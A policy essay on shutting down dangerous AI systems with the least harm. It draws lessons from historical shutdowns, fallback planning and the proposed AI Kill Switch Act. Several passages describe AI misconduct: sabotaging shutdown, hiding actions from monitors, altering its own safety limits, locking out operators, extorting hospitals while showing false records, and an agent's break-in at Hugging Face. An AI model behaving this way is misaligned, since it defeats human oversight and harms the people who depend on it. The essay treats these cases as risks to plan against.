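In both cases, people with a stake in the old arrangement can slow its removal, which is a reason to remove it quickly or to set dates that are hard to change. AI suppliers may be less of an obstacle than the managers who profited from half-finished reforms, because a supplier that withdraws one model can usually sell its customers another. But a supplier has much more to lose if the government wants all of its models withdrawn.

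### Where it breaks down

Shutting down an AI model can be easier to reverse than abolishing central planning was. An operator that has kept the model's weights and the machines to run them can restart it within hours, while no finance minister could have restored central planning over a weekend. This favours immediate shutdown when the evidence of danger is still weak, because a false alarm might disrupt users for only a few days. The benefit of being able to restart shrinks as the shutdown gets longer and users begin to lose customers or staff. Keeping the weights also leaves a risk that somebody could steal them.

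Immediate shutdown is also easier to justify when rival models exist. Most users of a withdrawn model can switch to a competitor's, whereas a country that gave up its planning ministry couldn't switch to another one. Switching won't work if the competitor lacks the capacity or its model has the same flaw.

The company that runs an AI system also has more control over a staged removal than Soviet planners had after firms stopped obeying them. It can close one customer's account and leave another's open, unless people have downloaded the model's weights.

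Even shock therapy took months, and firms had stocks of materials to use up, whereas an AI system can stop in the middle of a night shift. Evidence from the transitions therefore doesn't show what happens in the first hour after a shutdown, when a hospital may most need its fallback. This favours giving notice whenever the danger allows, even if only a few hours.

The deaths in Russia are also a weak basis for prediction, because some of the suggested causes, such as cheaper vodka and the loss of employers' clinics, have no obvious parallel in an AI shutdown. A shutdown could put people out of work by closing firms, but other firms would need extra staff to do the AI's work. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

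The greatest difference is the danger of waiting. Central planning did most of its economic damage slowly, through waste and shortages. Polish inflation was urgent in 1989, but one more month of it would not have killed thousands of people in a day, so reformers who favoured gradualism never had to weigh a sudden catastrophe against the disruption of rapid change. An AI system that attackers can use to make a weapon might kill that many in a day. This risk favours immediate shutdown, but how strongly depends on whether the risk during a delay is larger than the disruption the delay would avoid.

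### Japan turns off its reactors

Governments have sometimes shut down a technology because they feared a disaster, and these cases are closer to withdrawing a dangerous AI system. Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. By May 2012, it had taken all its reactors offline.

Power companies brought old, expensive fossil-fuel plants back into use. These plants could not safely cover the summer peak, so the government also asked people to use less electricity. It set regional reduction targets of up to 15% and advised households to use fans instead of air conditioning, or at least to set the air conditioning to 28°C.

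Regions that had relied more on nuclear power generally had higher targets, while Okinawa, which had used none, had no target. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, used these differences to study how the campaigns changed the number of deaths at a given temperature. Extreme heat killed more people where the targets were higher. They estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

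Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to use less electricity and raised deaths in very cold weather, but not in summer. This seems to conflict with the finding about heat. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka explain that prices rose by only 5 to 6% a year, and that these increases account for just 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. A study of prices would therefore miss most of the campaigns' effect.

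Both results come from statistical comparisons, and the earthquake may have had its own effects on health in some regions, which are hard to separate from those of the campaigns. If the estimate for summer is roughly right, though, many of the deaths were avoidable even with every reactor off. The government could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on and asked for larger electricity savings elsewhere.

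Japan's experience also suggests that a system that can be restarted quickly may still stay off for a long time. Many of its reactors were undamaged, but the first to restart under the new safety rules did so only in August 2015, and most of the others were still closed more than a decade after the accident. Engineers could have restarted some of them much sooner, but operators first had to satisfy regulators, courts and local governments. An AI company could likewise have a model ready to run in an hour but wait months for permission.

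### Germany replaces nuclear power with coal

In response to the same accident, Germany returned to an earlier plan to give up nuclear power by 2022. It closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, three more one at a time by 2019, and the last in April 2023, after a short extension during an energy crisis.

Germany had plenty of other power stations, so closing nuclear plants did not leave it short of electricity. It exported more electricity than it imported every year from 2010 to 2017. The harm came from the fuel those other power stations burned. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

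Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power station output to predict how much each station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Germany was building wind and solar power quickly at the time, but if the reactors had kept running, that new power could have displaced coal instead.

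The cost in euros depends on the value researchers put on a life. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* reports that an early version of the study valued a life at $7.9 million and put the cost of local pollution at $8.7 billion a year, which implies about 1,100 deaths a year. That version left out people in neighbouring countries, so it may have missed some of the harm.

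The benefits are more open to dispute. If a major nuclear accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if they reduced the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the closures worthwhile. Yet in a 2015 survey, more than 81% of German residents supported the phase-out. They may have misjudged the risk, as the researchers suggest, or they may have been willing to pay extra to rule out a disaster. This disagreement will be harder to settle for AI, because there are no decades of accident records to estimate the risk from.

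The German figures are weaker evidence against slow removal than they seem. Of the 11 gigawatts of nuclear capacity that closed by 2017, 8.4 closed in 2011, so the study mostly measures the effects of an abrupt closure. But the harm continued for years afterwards because the replacement power was worse for people's health. Similarly, giving users more time to leave an AI system would not help much if they moved to a less accurate one.

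### Sri Lanka bans chemical fertiliser

On 6 May 2021 Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertilisers and pesticides, effective immediately. The government said it wanted to protect public health, but it was also short of foreign currency and was spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that only eight months earlier, the agriculture minister had planned to increase the use of organic fertiliser by up to 30% over three years.

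Sri Lanka's farmers were not ready for the agrochemical ban. Global Voices' *Sri Lanka sacks agricultural scientist for raising concerns over agro chemical ban* (2021) cites a survey in which 76% of farmers said they relied heavily on chemicals. Many supported the move to organic farming, but 80% said they needed at least a year to prepare. The number of licensed organic fertiliser producers rose from about 27 to more than 200 by the end of the year, but the quality of their products varied widely. The authorities also rejected a large shipment of seaweed fertiliser from China over concerns about microbes.

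*Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) measured the damage by comparing customs records for banned and unbanned products and estimating rice yields from satellite images. Fertiliser imports fell by more than 99% within four months. Rice yields fell by 32% in the next main growing season, although farmers planted as much land as before.

Ghose and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate that the ban did as much harm as a 1.5% cut in average income, and that farmers' losses were equivalent to a 4 to 8% cut in their income. The true loss could have been larger, because in the model farmers keep half of their usual fertiliser and no crop's yield falls by more than about 14%. It could also have been smaller, because the model treats the whole rise in fertiliser prices between 2019 and 2022 as an effect of the ban, although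 world prices were rising too.

The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 24 November 2021, less than seven months after imposing them. Fertiliser remained scarce because world prices were at record levels, the rupee was losing value, and importers could not get the bank guarantees they needed. Drechsel and colleagues write that the situation improved only slowly in 2023, after Sri Lanka got a $3 billion loan from the IMF.

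Official figures in the Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning show the effect on paddy (unmilled rice):

| Growing seasons | Paddy output, million tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2020/21 and 2021, before the effects of the ban | 5.15 |
| 2021/22 and 2022 | 3.39 |
| 2022/23 and 2023 | 4.51 |

Output was still 12% below its earlier level in the second year. The currency crisis would have caused some of this shortfall even without a ban, and nobody has separated the two effects cleanly.

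Making the change more slowly would have reduced the damage in Sri Lanka, but it could not have made a complete ban work. Drechsel and colleagues added up all the compost, manure and straw that the country could collect. Judging by their figures, these could have supplied about a sixth of the nitrogen its rice needed in 2021, and only about half after several years of investment. Filling the remaining gap with imported seaweed fertiliser would have cost $159 million a year, compared with $114 million for all the urea (a chemical fertiliser) that rice had needed before.

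An AI system could present the same problem. If simpler software cannot do its work and not enough people can be trained to do it, staged decommissioning only postpones the loss. The government or company then has to decide whether it can do without that work.

### Iraq dismisses its officials and soldiers

In May 2003, weeks after the US-led invasion of Iraq, the occupation's administrator, Paul Bremer, issued two orders a week apart. The first barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from government jobs and removed party members from the top three layers of management. The second dissolved the army.

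US military planners had expected to remove only about 6,000 people, and Bremer expected the first order to affect about 20,000. RAND's 2009 history *Occupying Iraq* puts the number at about 30,000 senior party members, while *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner 2010) puts it at 85,000 to 100,000 people, including 40,000 schoolteachers. These two figures may differ partly because one counts the people the order targeted and the other counts everyone who lost a job.

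Nobody was ready to replace the officials. The health ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officers. Party members could appeal, but Bremer put a relative of Ahmed Chalabi in charge of the council that handled the appeals. Chalabi, a returned exile, had pushed for a deep purge.

The army had 385,000 members, and the new force meant to replace it did not yet exist. *Security Sector Reform*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the war, points out that former soldiers could apply to join the new force. In the meantime they had lost their jobs, and many had weapons. Pfiffner argues that both orders fed the insurgency that followed.

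Bremer told Lopez in a National Review interview that there was no army left to disband because its soldiers had gone home. RAND agrees that the army had deserted en masse and adds that looters had already stripped most public buildings, so the orders can't have caused all of the chaos. But Bremer's defence doesn't explain why the army could not return. According to Pfiffner, 137,000 applicants had already registered to come back, and intelligence estimates suggested that the occupiers could have recalled most of the army within two weeks.

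Recovery took many years. *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (International Center for Transitional Justice, 2013) attributes the collapse of many state functions to the purge and quotes a report that described the controversy as unfinished after nine years.

An AI shutdown would probably do less harm than the dismissals in Iraq, because withdrawing a model does not leave hundreds of thousands of soldiers unemployed. Iraq is more useful as a warning about choosing what to remove. ICTJ recommends vetting people individually instead of dismissing everyone of a certain rank. A government that banned all of one supplier's AI could make a similar mistake by removing a translation tool along with the model that worried it. However, vetting takes time, and in an emergency there may not be enough time to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones.

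### The world gives up CFCs

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went much better. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts, but the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. As substitutes improved, they agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their own deadline to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer countries covered their extra costs. Asthma inhalers and a few other essential products got temporary exemptions. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, and people were able to keep using refrigerators during the phase-out.

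Many manufacturers first switched from CFCs to chemicals that did less damage to the ozone layer, then to others that did not damage it but were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. Switching was still worthwhile, because the first substitutes let manufacturers stop using CFCs years before better ones were available.

Some economists doubt that the treaty deserves all the credit. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made many of the early cuts without it. Enforcement was also imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

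The CFC phase-out had advantages that an AI removal might lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The danger also grew gradually, so a few more years of CFCs in asthma inhalers could not cause a sudden disaster, although the ozone layer will take until about 2040 to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world and until about 2066 over Antarctica. Governments could therefore allow exemptions and long deadlines that would be reckless for an AI system that one attacker could turn into a weapon.

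### Which findings carry over?

The best-supported lesson for AI is that what replaces a system matters at least as much as how quickly it is removed. Some US agencies dropped Claude within days without much visible trouble because they had other models ready, while Germany had years to plan its reactor closures and still burned more coal than it would have with the reactors open. This pattern probably holds for AI too, since it appears in such different settings. But because these are all famous cases, they can't show how often removals go well.

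Restarting an AI system after several months will probably also not immediately restore the work that depended on it. Sri Lankan farmers could not get back a lost harvest, and the accounting firm that lost its software needed about two years to recover.

The post-communist evidence gives only moderate support to the claim that people who profit from a half-finished removal will obstruct the rest. DuPont's change of position suggests that suppliers are more likely to cooperate if they can sell the replacement.

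A supply chain collapse like the Soviet one is unlikely while people still choose their own suppliers and can contact them without AI. It would become more likely if firms let AI agents choose suppliers and stopped keeping the records that people would need to take over from them.

The estimates of deaths and lost income do not transfer to AI. The estimates for Japan depended on hot summers and air conditioning, and those for Sri Lanka depended on a crop that needs a lot of nitrogen. An estimate for AI has to start with the specific work that would stop and the people who would suffer as a result.

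The success of gradual reform in China also doesn't justify removing an AI system slowly when it could cause a sudden catastrophe. Even the German result depends on how risky the reactors were. If keeping them had carried a 5% chance each year of a €500 billion accident, closing them would have avoided an expected loss of €25 billion a year, at least three times what the closures cost.

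## What can be prepared in advance so that a shutdown does less harm?

Suppliers, their customers and governments can all prepare for a shutdown before anyone has a reason to order one. Banks and hospitals already have to plan for losing other computer systems, and their experience suggests that a plan is much more useful if staff have practised it. The leading US bill on AI shutdowns would let the government order one but would not require anyone to have a fallback ready.

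### Falling back to an older model

Under a proposal known as *safe fallback*, regulators would make AI suppliers prepare a replacement for each important use of a model. The replacement would usually be a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, but it could also be software without AI. This requirement resembles the rule that hospitals must have backup power, except that the supplier would sometimes turn off the main system on purpose.

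An imagined example from before the release of GPT-5 shows how this could work. A company uses GPT-5, running on OpenAI's servers, to detect attacks on its network. OpenAI then gets credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are preparing an attack together, so the company can no longer rely on the model for its defence. OpenAI and the company follow a plan that they have already tested:

1. OpenAI notifies every customer that uses GPT-5 for cyberdefence.
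2. It immediately sends their requests to GPT-4 instead, and rewrites the instructions in the form that suits the older model.
3. OpenAI makes its checks for misuse more sensitive, and the company's on-call security experts start checking the network alongside GPT-4.
4. If the danger seems wider, OpenAI also moves customers who use GPT-5 for other work.
5. OpenAI brings GPT-5 back once it has stopped the attack, found the cause and fixed it.

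Suppliers are unlikely to prepare enough for a shutdown voluntarily, because they earn money while a dangerous model keeps running, and other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. They may also be slow to fix ordinary faults. When GPT-4 began to produce nonsense in February 2024, OpenAI took about seven hours to fix it. The delay was a nuisance for people drafting emails, but a hospital using the model to control drug doses would have needed a replacement within minutes.

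An older model from the same supplier has some practical advantages over a competitor's. The computers that ran GPT-5 can run GPT-4, so a shortage of capacity is less likely than if every customer switched to another company at once. The customer also already has a contract and may have security approval, which took the Pentagon much longer to arrange than installing a new model did.

However, the older model may share the fault, for example if attackers have broken into the supplier's servers. A competitor's model reduces this risk, and software without AI reduces it further but can do less of the AI system's work. A supplier doesn't know in advance what will go wrong, so for the most critical uses it would make sense to have more than one kind of fallback and choose between them when a shutdown happens.

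The older model may also be too weak. Suppose GPT-5 misses 2 attacks in every 100 and GPT-4 misses 15, but the human experts catch 5 of those 15. The company then misses 10 in every 100, five times as many as before. If it faces 20 attacks a week, about two a week will get through instead of two every five weeks. The company might accept this for three days but not for a year.

Cyberdefence is an especially hard case because the fallback, unlike one that drafts letters for an insurer, has to cope with whatever AI the attackers are using. If a company fell back on GPT-4 while attackers had GPT-5, for example, GPT-4 would have to defend against the newer model. Even if the fallback stays the same, it becomes a worse defence as attackers get better models.

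Someone also has to keep the older fallback model working. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after launching it. Customers' programs also change, and may come to rely on features that the older model lacks. A supplier could find such problems early by sending 1% of its ordinary requests to the fallback. For a customer that makes a million requests a day, those 10,000 daily tests would reveal a broken connection within minutes, but not whether the fallback could handle all million requests.

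### What banks have to plan for

EU financial firms already have a duty similar to safe fallback. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to have an exit plan for every outside computing service that supports a critical function. Firms must identify alternatives, work out how to move their data and test the plan. A bank that uses an AI model on a supplier's servers to stop fraudulent payments would probably need an exit plan for it.

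DORA also requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with computing suppliers. A similar register would have saved the Pentagon's contractors some of the time they spent finding out where they used Claude. Regulators collect the DORA registers, so they can see when many firms rely on the same supplier. To find out whether the alternatives could cope with an AI shutdown, they would also need to count how many firms name the same fallback in their exit plans.

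An exit plan is more useful when a system is retired in stages than when it is shut down immediately. Under DORA, contracts for critical services must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves to a replacement. This helps a bank that is leaving because of poor service, but a supplier could not keep a model running after a government ordered it to stop. For sudden failures, firms need the separate continuity plans that DORA requires them to test at least once a year.

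Large banks also have to plan for their own failure. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, governments required *resolution plans*, or living wills, which set out how to sell or wind up a bank without stopping the services that people need. In April 2016, US regulators found the plans of five of the country's eight most important banks not credible and told the banks to correct them.

These plans have a mixed record in real emergencies. When the Spanish bank Banco Popular ran out of cash in June 2017, European authorities sold it to Santander overnight for one euro, and its branches opened as usual the next morning. The authorities had planned to keep the bank going by making its investors absorb the losses, but decided that a sale would work better. Their legal powers and knowledge of the bank mattered more than following the plan.

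Swiss authorities also had a plan for Credit Suisse. When the bank got into trouble in March 2023, they instead arranged for its rival UBS to take it over with government guarantees, partly because they feared that using the plan could set off a wider crisis. Officials may likewise refuse to use a shutdown plan for AI if they think it would cause a panic. They are more likely to trust a plan they have seen work on a small scale.

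### What hospitals learn from outages

Hospitals have *downtime procedures* for when computers fail. Staff might write orders on paper and work from printed lists of patients' medicines. US hospitals must have a contingency plan for losing electronic records. They must also hold emergency exercises at least twice a year, though these can cover floods or epidemics instead of computer failures.

Many hospitals had to use their outage plans on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Some systems at Seattle Children's were down for 12 hours, although the hospital's record system had apps that ran on iPads (Becker's Hospital Review, 2024). The hospital cancelled all outpatient appointments and nonemergency surgery that day and had restored its systems by 22 July.

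Seattle Children's coped partly by doing less. This makes planning easier, because a fallback only has to cover the work that can't wait. It also means a plan that works for three days may fail over three months.

Longer outages can be deadly. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals, in which criminals lock the computers and demand money. They found that hospitals treated about a fifth fewer patients in the first week, and that patients already in hospital when the attack began were more likely to die. These hospitals were legally required to plan for losing their records, so having a plan was evidently not enough to prevent this harm. But the study can't show how many more patients would have died without one.

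Parkview Health, a US hospital group, now keeps a copy of its patient records on a separate system that staff can read on their phones. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* repeats a claim from the group's news release that long outages of electronic records are associated with a 20% rise in deaths within 30 days among some patients. Parkview had a reason to choose an alarming figure, but it points in the same direction as the ransomware study.

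Even a separate backup can have a hidden dependence on something that fails along with the main system. When Hurricane Sandy flooded Bellevue Hospital in New York in 2012, its emergency generators were safe on the 13th floor, but their fuel pumps were in the basement. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients. A fallback for an AI system could fail in the same way if, for instance, its users had to sign in through the system that had stopped.

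The best way to find such weaknesses is to switch systems off deliberately. Netflix regularly practises moving all its customers away from one of the regions where it rents computers. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in September 2015 and took down many other websites, Netflix moved its customers and reported only a brief interruption. Although this is the company's own account, it is one of the clearer cases of a drill that helped in a real failure. In Becker's Hospital Review, an executive at Erlanger Health System in Tennessee similarly urged hospitals to practise their downtime procedures before they need them.

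Drills are better for testing an organisation than for keeping its staff skilled. Suppose a hospital switches off its alarm-sorting tool for one eight-hour shift every three months, or only 32 hours a year. A nurse who works 36 hours a week would be on duty for less than one drill a year on average, which is too little practice to maintain a difficult skill. To prevent deskilling, the hospital would also need to have each nurse work some ordinary shifts without the tool.

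### Designing the off switch first

Bruce (2026) reported in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some hospitals have started to design a way to switch off an AI tool before they introduce it. UCHealth in Colorado uses AI agents for scheduling and paperwork. According to an article on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), these agents can be switched off immediately and cannot order tests or treatment. They start in a "shadow-like mode", in which staff can compare an agent's work with their own before relying on it. They get more independence only when they prove accurate.

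Keeping the agents away from orders makes them less dangerous and limits dependence on them. Staff at UCHealth still sign every order and note, so they get some practice making decisions, provided they don't approve whatever the AI suggests. The hospital could also use shadow mode in reverse, with staff doing a sample of the work without seeing the agent's answers, so that managers find out whether people could still take over.

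The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) described an urgent need for health systems to plan how to prevent, identify and track harm to patients from AI tools. A hospital that can't detect harm from a tool has no good way to decide when to switch it off. It also won't know whether switching the tool off did more harm than keeping it, unless it measured how patients fared before the shutdown.

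### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security require some AI companies to be able to cut off individual users, end all access or shut a system down. The requirement would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offering them to others had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

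The department could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the systems that monitor it or could shut it down.
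- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

A company would have 15 days to report such an incident after learning of it. That is reasonable for a careful report but much too long for a warning. If a company waited until the fifteenth day to report, the government might not know until then that it had a reason to use its emergency power.

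A company that received an order would have to preserve the system's weights and operating records. These would help investigators, and the weights would also allow the company to restart the system later. The company would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. But the bill sets no minimum notice period, so a hospital might learn of a shutdown only when its tool stopped working.

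The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would then have five days to decide. If it didn't reply in time, the request would fail. Asking would not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before anyone had to rule on it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

This is a sensible rule for a real emergency, because a dangerous system should not stay on while the order is disputed. But it means that critical users need a fallback that lasts at least a week, even if the order turns out to be wrong. The bill gives those users no right of their own to appeal, although the shutdown could harm them more than it harms the company. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one, so users would find it hard to plan.

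### Considering a backup is not requiring one

When the department writes its rules under the bill, it must consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps, according to how serious and immediate the risk is. A company might slow a system down, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it "to a backup system or an earlier version". The department must also consider the risk of these measures disrupting critical infrastructure.

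A department could consider all this, require no backup, and still comply with the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' description of the bill, states that it would "authorize and establish" a graduated response, but the bill's text requires only the ability to cut off users and shut the system down.

The emergency power has a similar gap. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the bill does not require the department to weigh the harm the order would do to users. Suppose one system writes advertisements, another schedules ambulances, and both start hiding their actions from monitors in the same way. The same order could be proportionate in both cases, though shutting down the second system might kill people. The department would have to report to Congress on the incident,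 the company and the order, but not on what happened to the people who lost the system.

Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, compared it to brakes that let a car go faster. He predicted that developers with reliable controls could sell AI for higher-stakes work. If he is right, the bill would lead hospitals and power companies to adopt systems they would otherwise have avoided. The lack of any new duty to prepare for losing AI would then be more serious, because they would depend on it more.

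A modest change to the law would close much of this gap. The law could require suppliers to test a fallback every year for customers who do critical work, and require those customers to tell the supplier what the work is. Suppliers need to be told because they often don't know what a customer uses a model for, particularly if the customer bought it through another company. The law could also set out in advance which uses to restore first.

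The bill has not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. It would have a good chance of getting attention then, because Lieu will be the fourth most senior Democrat in a House his party controls.

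McEachran reports that members of Congress introduced two related bills in September. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican from New Jersey, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act to keep people in control of complex AI systems.

### California and Britain

California came closer to enacting a shutdown law two years earlier, when its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to adapt, and would have required developers to have a kill switch and plans for safety testing, according to *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. Developers would also have had to consider, where appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Like the federal bill, it did not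 require a fallback.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of an AI system, regardless of where people used it. The institute, a free-market think tank, accuses him of forgetting this principle in an executive order he signed about 18 months later.

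Newsom's objection applies to the federal bill too. The cost of training a model gives a rough idea of how capable and perhaps how dangerous it is, but hardly any idea of how much people depend on it. A model that directs ambulances but was cheap to train would fall outside both bills. A better law would base the requirement for an off switch on the model's abilities and the requirement for a fallback on its uses.

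The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The headline quotes an objection to the idea, that superintelligent systems created in the US would overwhelm Britain anyway.

Many of the AI systems that Britain uses run under American control. This is a serious objection to relying on a British switch to stop dangerous AI, but it is also a reason for Britain to prepare fallbacks. When the US government acted against Anthropic's two models in June 2026, customers everywhere lost them. A British hospital could lose an American model in the same way, whether or not Britain has its own switch, but the British government could require the hospital to prepare for that.

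### Would a compulsory switch create new dangers?

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that the switch itself could cause a disaster. If AI agents run parts of banking, power and water supply, they say, a compulsory off switch would build a point of failure into all of them. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, compares the switch to a chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to listen. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in the chip's access system.

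The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, because the chip gave the government access it would not otherwise have had, whereas under the bill officials would order a company to shut down its own system. Companies that run models on their own servers can already do this. Still, a single tool that can stop a model for every customer would attract attackers, and an employee could use it by mistake. Suppliers could reduce these risks by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, although this would add some delay.

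Fallbacks would also help here, because an attacker gains much less from switching off a bank's AI if the bank can move to another system within minutes. The CyberScoop article instead favours compulsory testing by simulated attackers, stronger security requirements and clear rules about who pays for damage. These measures would make emergencies rarer, but users would still need a fallback for the ones that happened.

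The article also warns that foreign governments will avoid American AI if a law lets the US switch it off. The June shutdown, which needed no such law, already gives them reason to worry.

In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a scenario in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would expose critical infrastructure to new risks, so regulators should concentrate on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. They are right that a switch may fail against a system that resists it. But most reasons for a shutdown don't involve such a system, and their call for resilience fits well with a duty to have fallbacks.

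In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use one, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. This is a fair criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act's last category of incident. A broad reading of that category would let the government shut down almost any AI system, because these systems often pursue a goal in a way that their developers didn't intend.

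Lieu answers that the government already shuts down AI systems, but with tools designed for other purposes. In June it used export controls, which left officials no option between doing nothing and a shutdown "felt around the world". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein drew a similar conclusion from the episode, arguing that the US has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

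Lieu has a good case for setting the rules in advance, but his bill might not have covered the two events that prompted it. The June order followed a judgement that the models' safeguards were too weak, not an actual incident. The other event was a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the break-in took place outside the test, but that question would be better settled before an emergency.

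### Why cutting the power may not work

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut the electricity quickly within the law. The report places cutting the power last of six steps for dealing with an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, because it is the least precise and most damaging.

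Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that adapts a leading developer's model for cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the adapted model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It shows the firm false records, so nobody there notices. The developer has no control over the adapted version.

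The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help in this case. The firm would be too small for the act to cover, unless officials used their power to widen the definition, and the developer would have nothing to switch off. According to Colgan and colleagues, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time. They also criticise existing proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

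Officials would also have to find the right building. Even then, backup power could keep the system running, as it did for data centres in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Cutting off a shared building could also harm other tenants with worse backup arrangements.

Texas has gone further than most states in preparing to cut off power to data centres. Governor Greg Abbott signed a law in June 2025 that allows this during grid emergencies, and regulators then began to work out when and how, The Spokesman-Review reported. The purpose is to save electricity for everyone else, after more than 200 Texans died in a winter storm in 2021. A data centre can switch to its own generators and keep running without defeating that purpose. To stop an AI system, officials would have to shut down the generators too.

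If nobody can stop the system, a fallback can keep essential services going but can't end the danger. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in measures that limit what an AI system could attack. A water company could, for example, make its pumps impossible to operate over the internet. That would protect the pumps from a rogue AI system, and staff who learned to run them by hand would also be better prepared for an ordinary shutdown.

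## When is immediate shutdown better than a staged one?

Each month of delay before a shutdown gives users more time to prepare but exposes everyone to the system's dangers for another month. Preparation usually helps most at the start, because users fill the most serious gaps first, while the danger may be as high in the sixth month as in the first. Waiting therefore tends to become less worthwhile over time, and if a system is dangerous enough, even the first month of waiting does more harm than good.

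### A simple model of timing

A simple model illustrates this trade-off, using hypothetical numbers. Suppose that switching a system off at once would do A units of harm, and that preparing for T months first would reduce this to A·e^(−T/τ). The letter τ (tau) stands for the number of months users need to remove about 63% of the disruption. Each month of operation carries a chance h of an accident that does L units of harm, so the hazard of keeping the system is hL a month. Removing the system over T months then has an expected cost of

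A·e^(−T/τ) + hLT

which is lowest when

T = τ·ln(A/(τhL)).

If hL is at least A/τ, the best T is zero and the system should go off at once.

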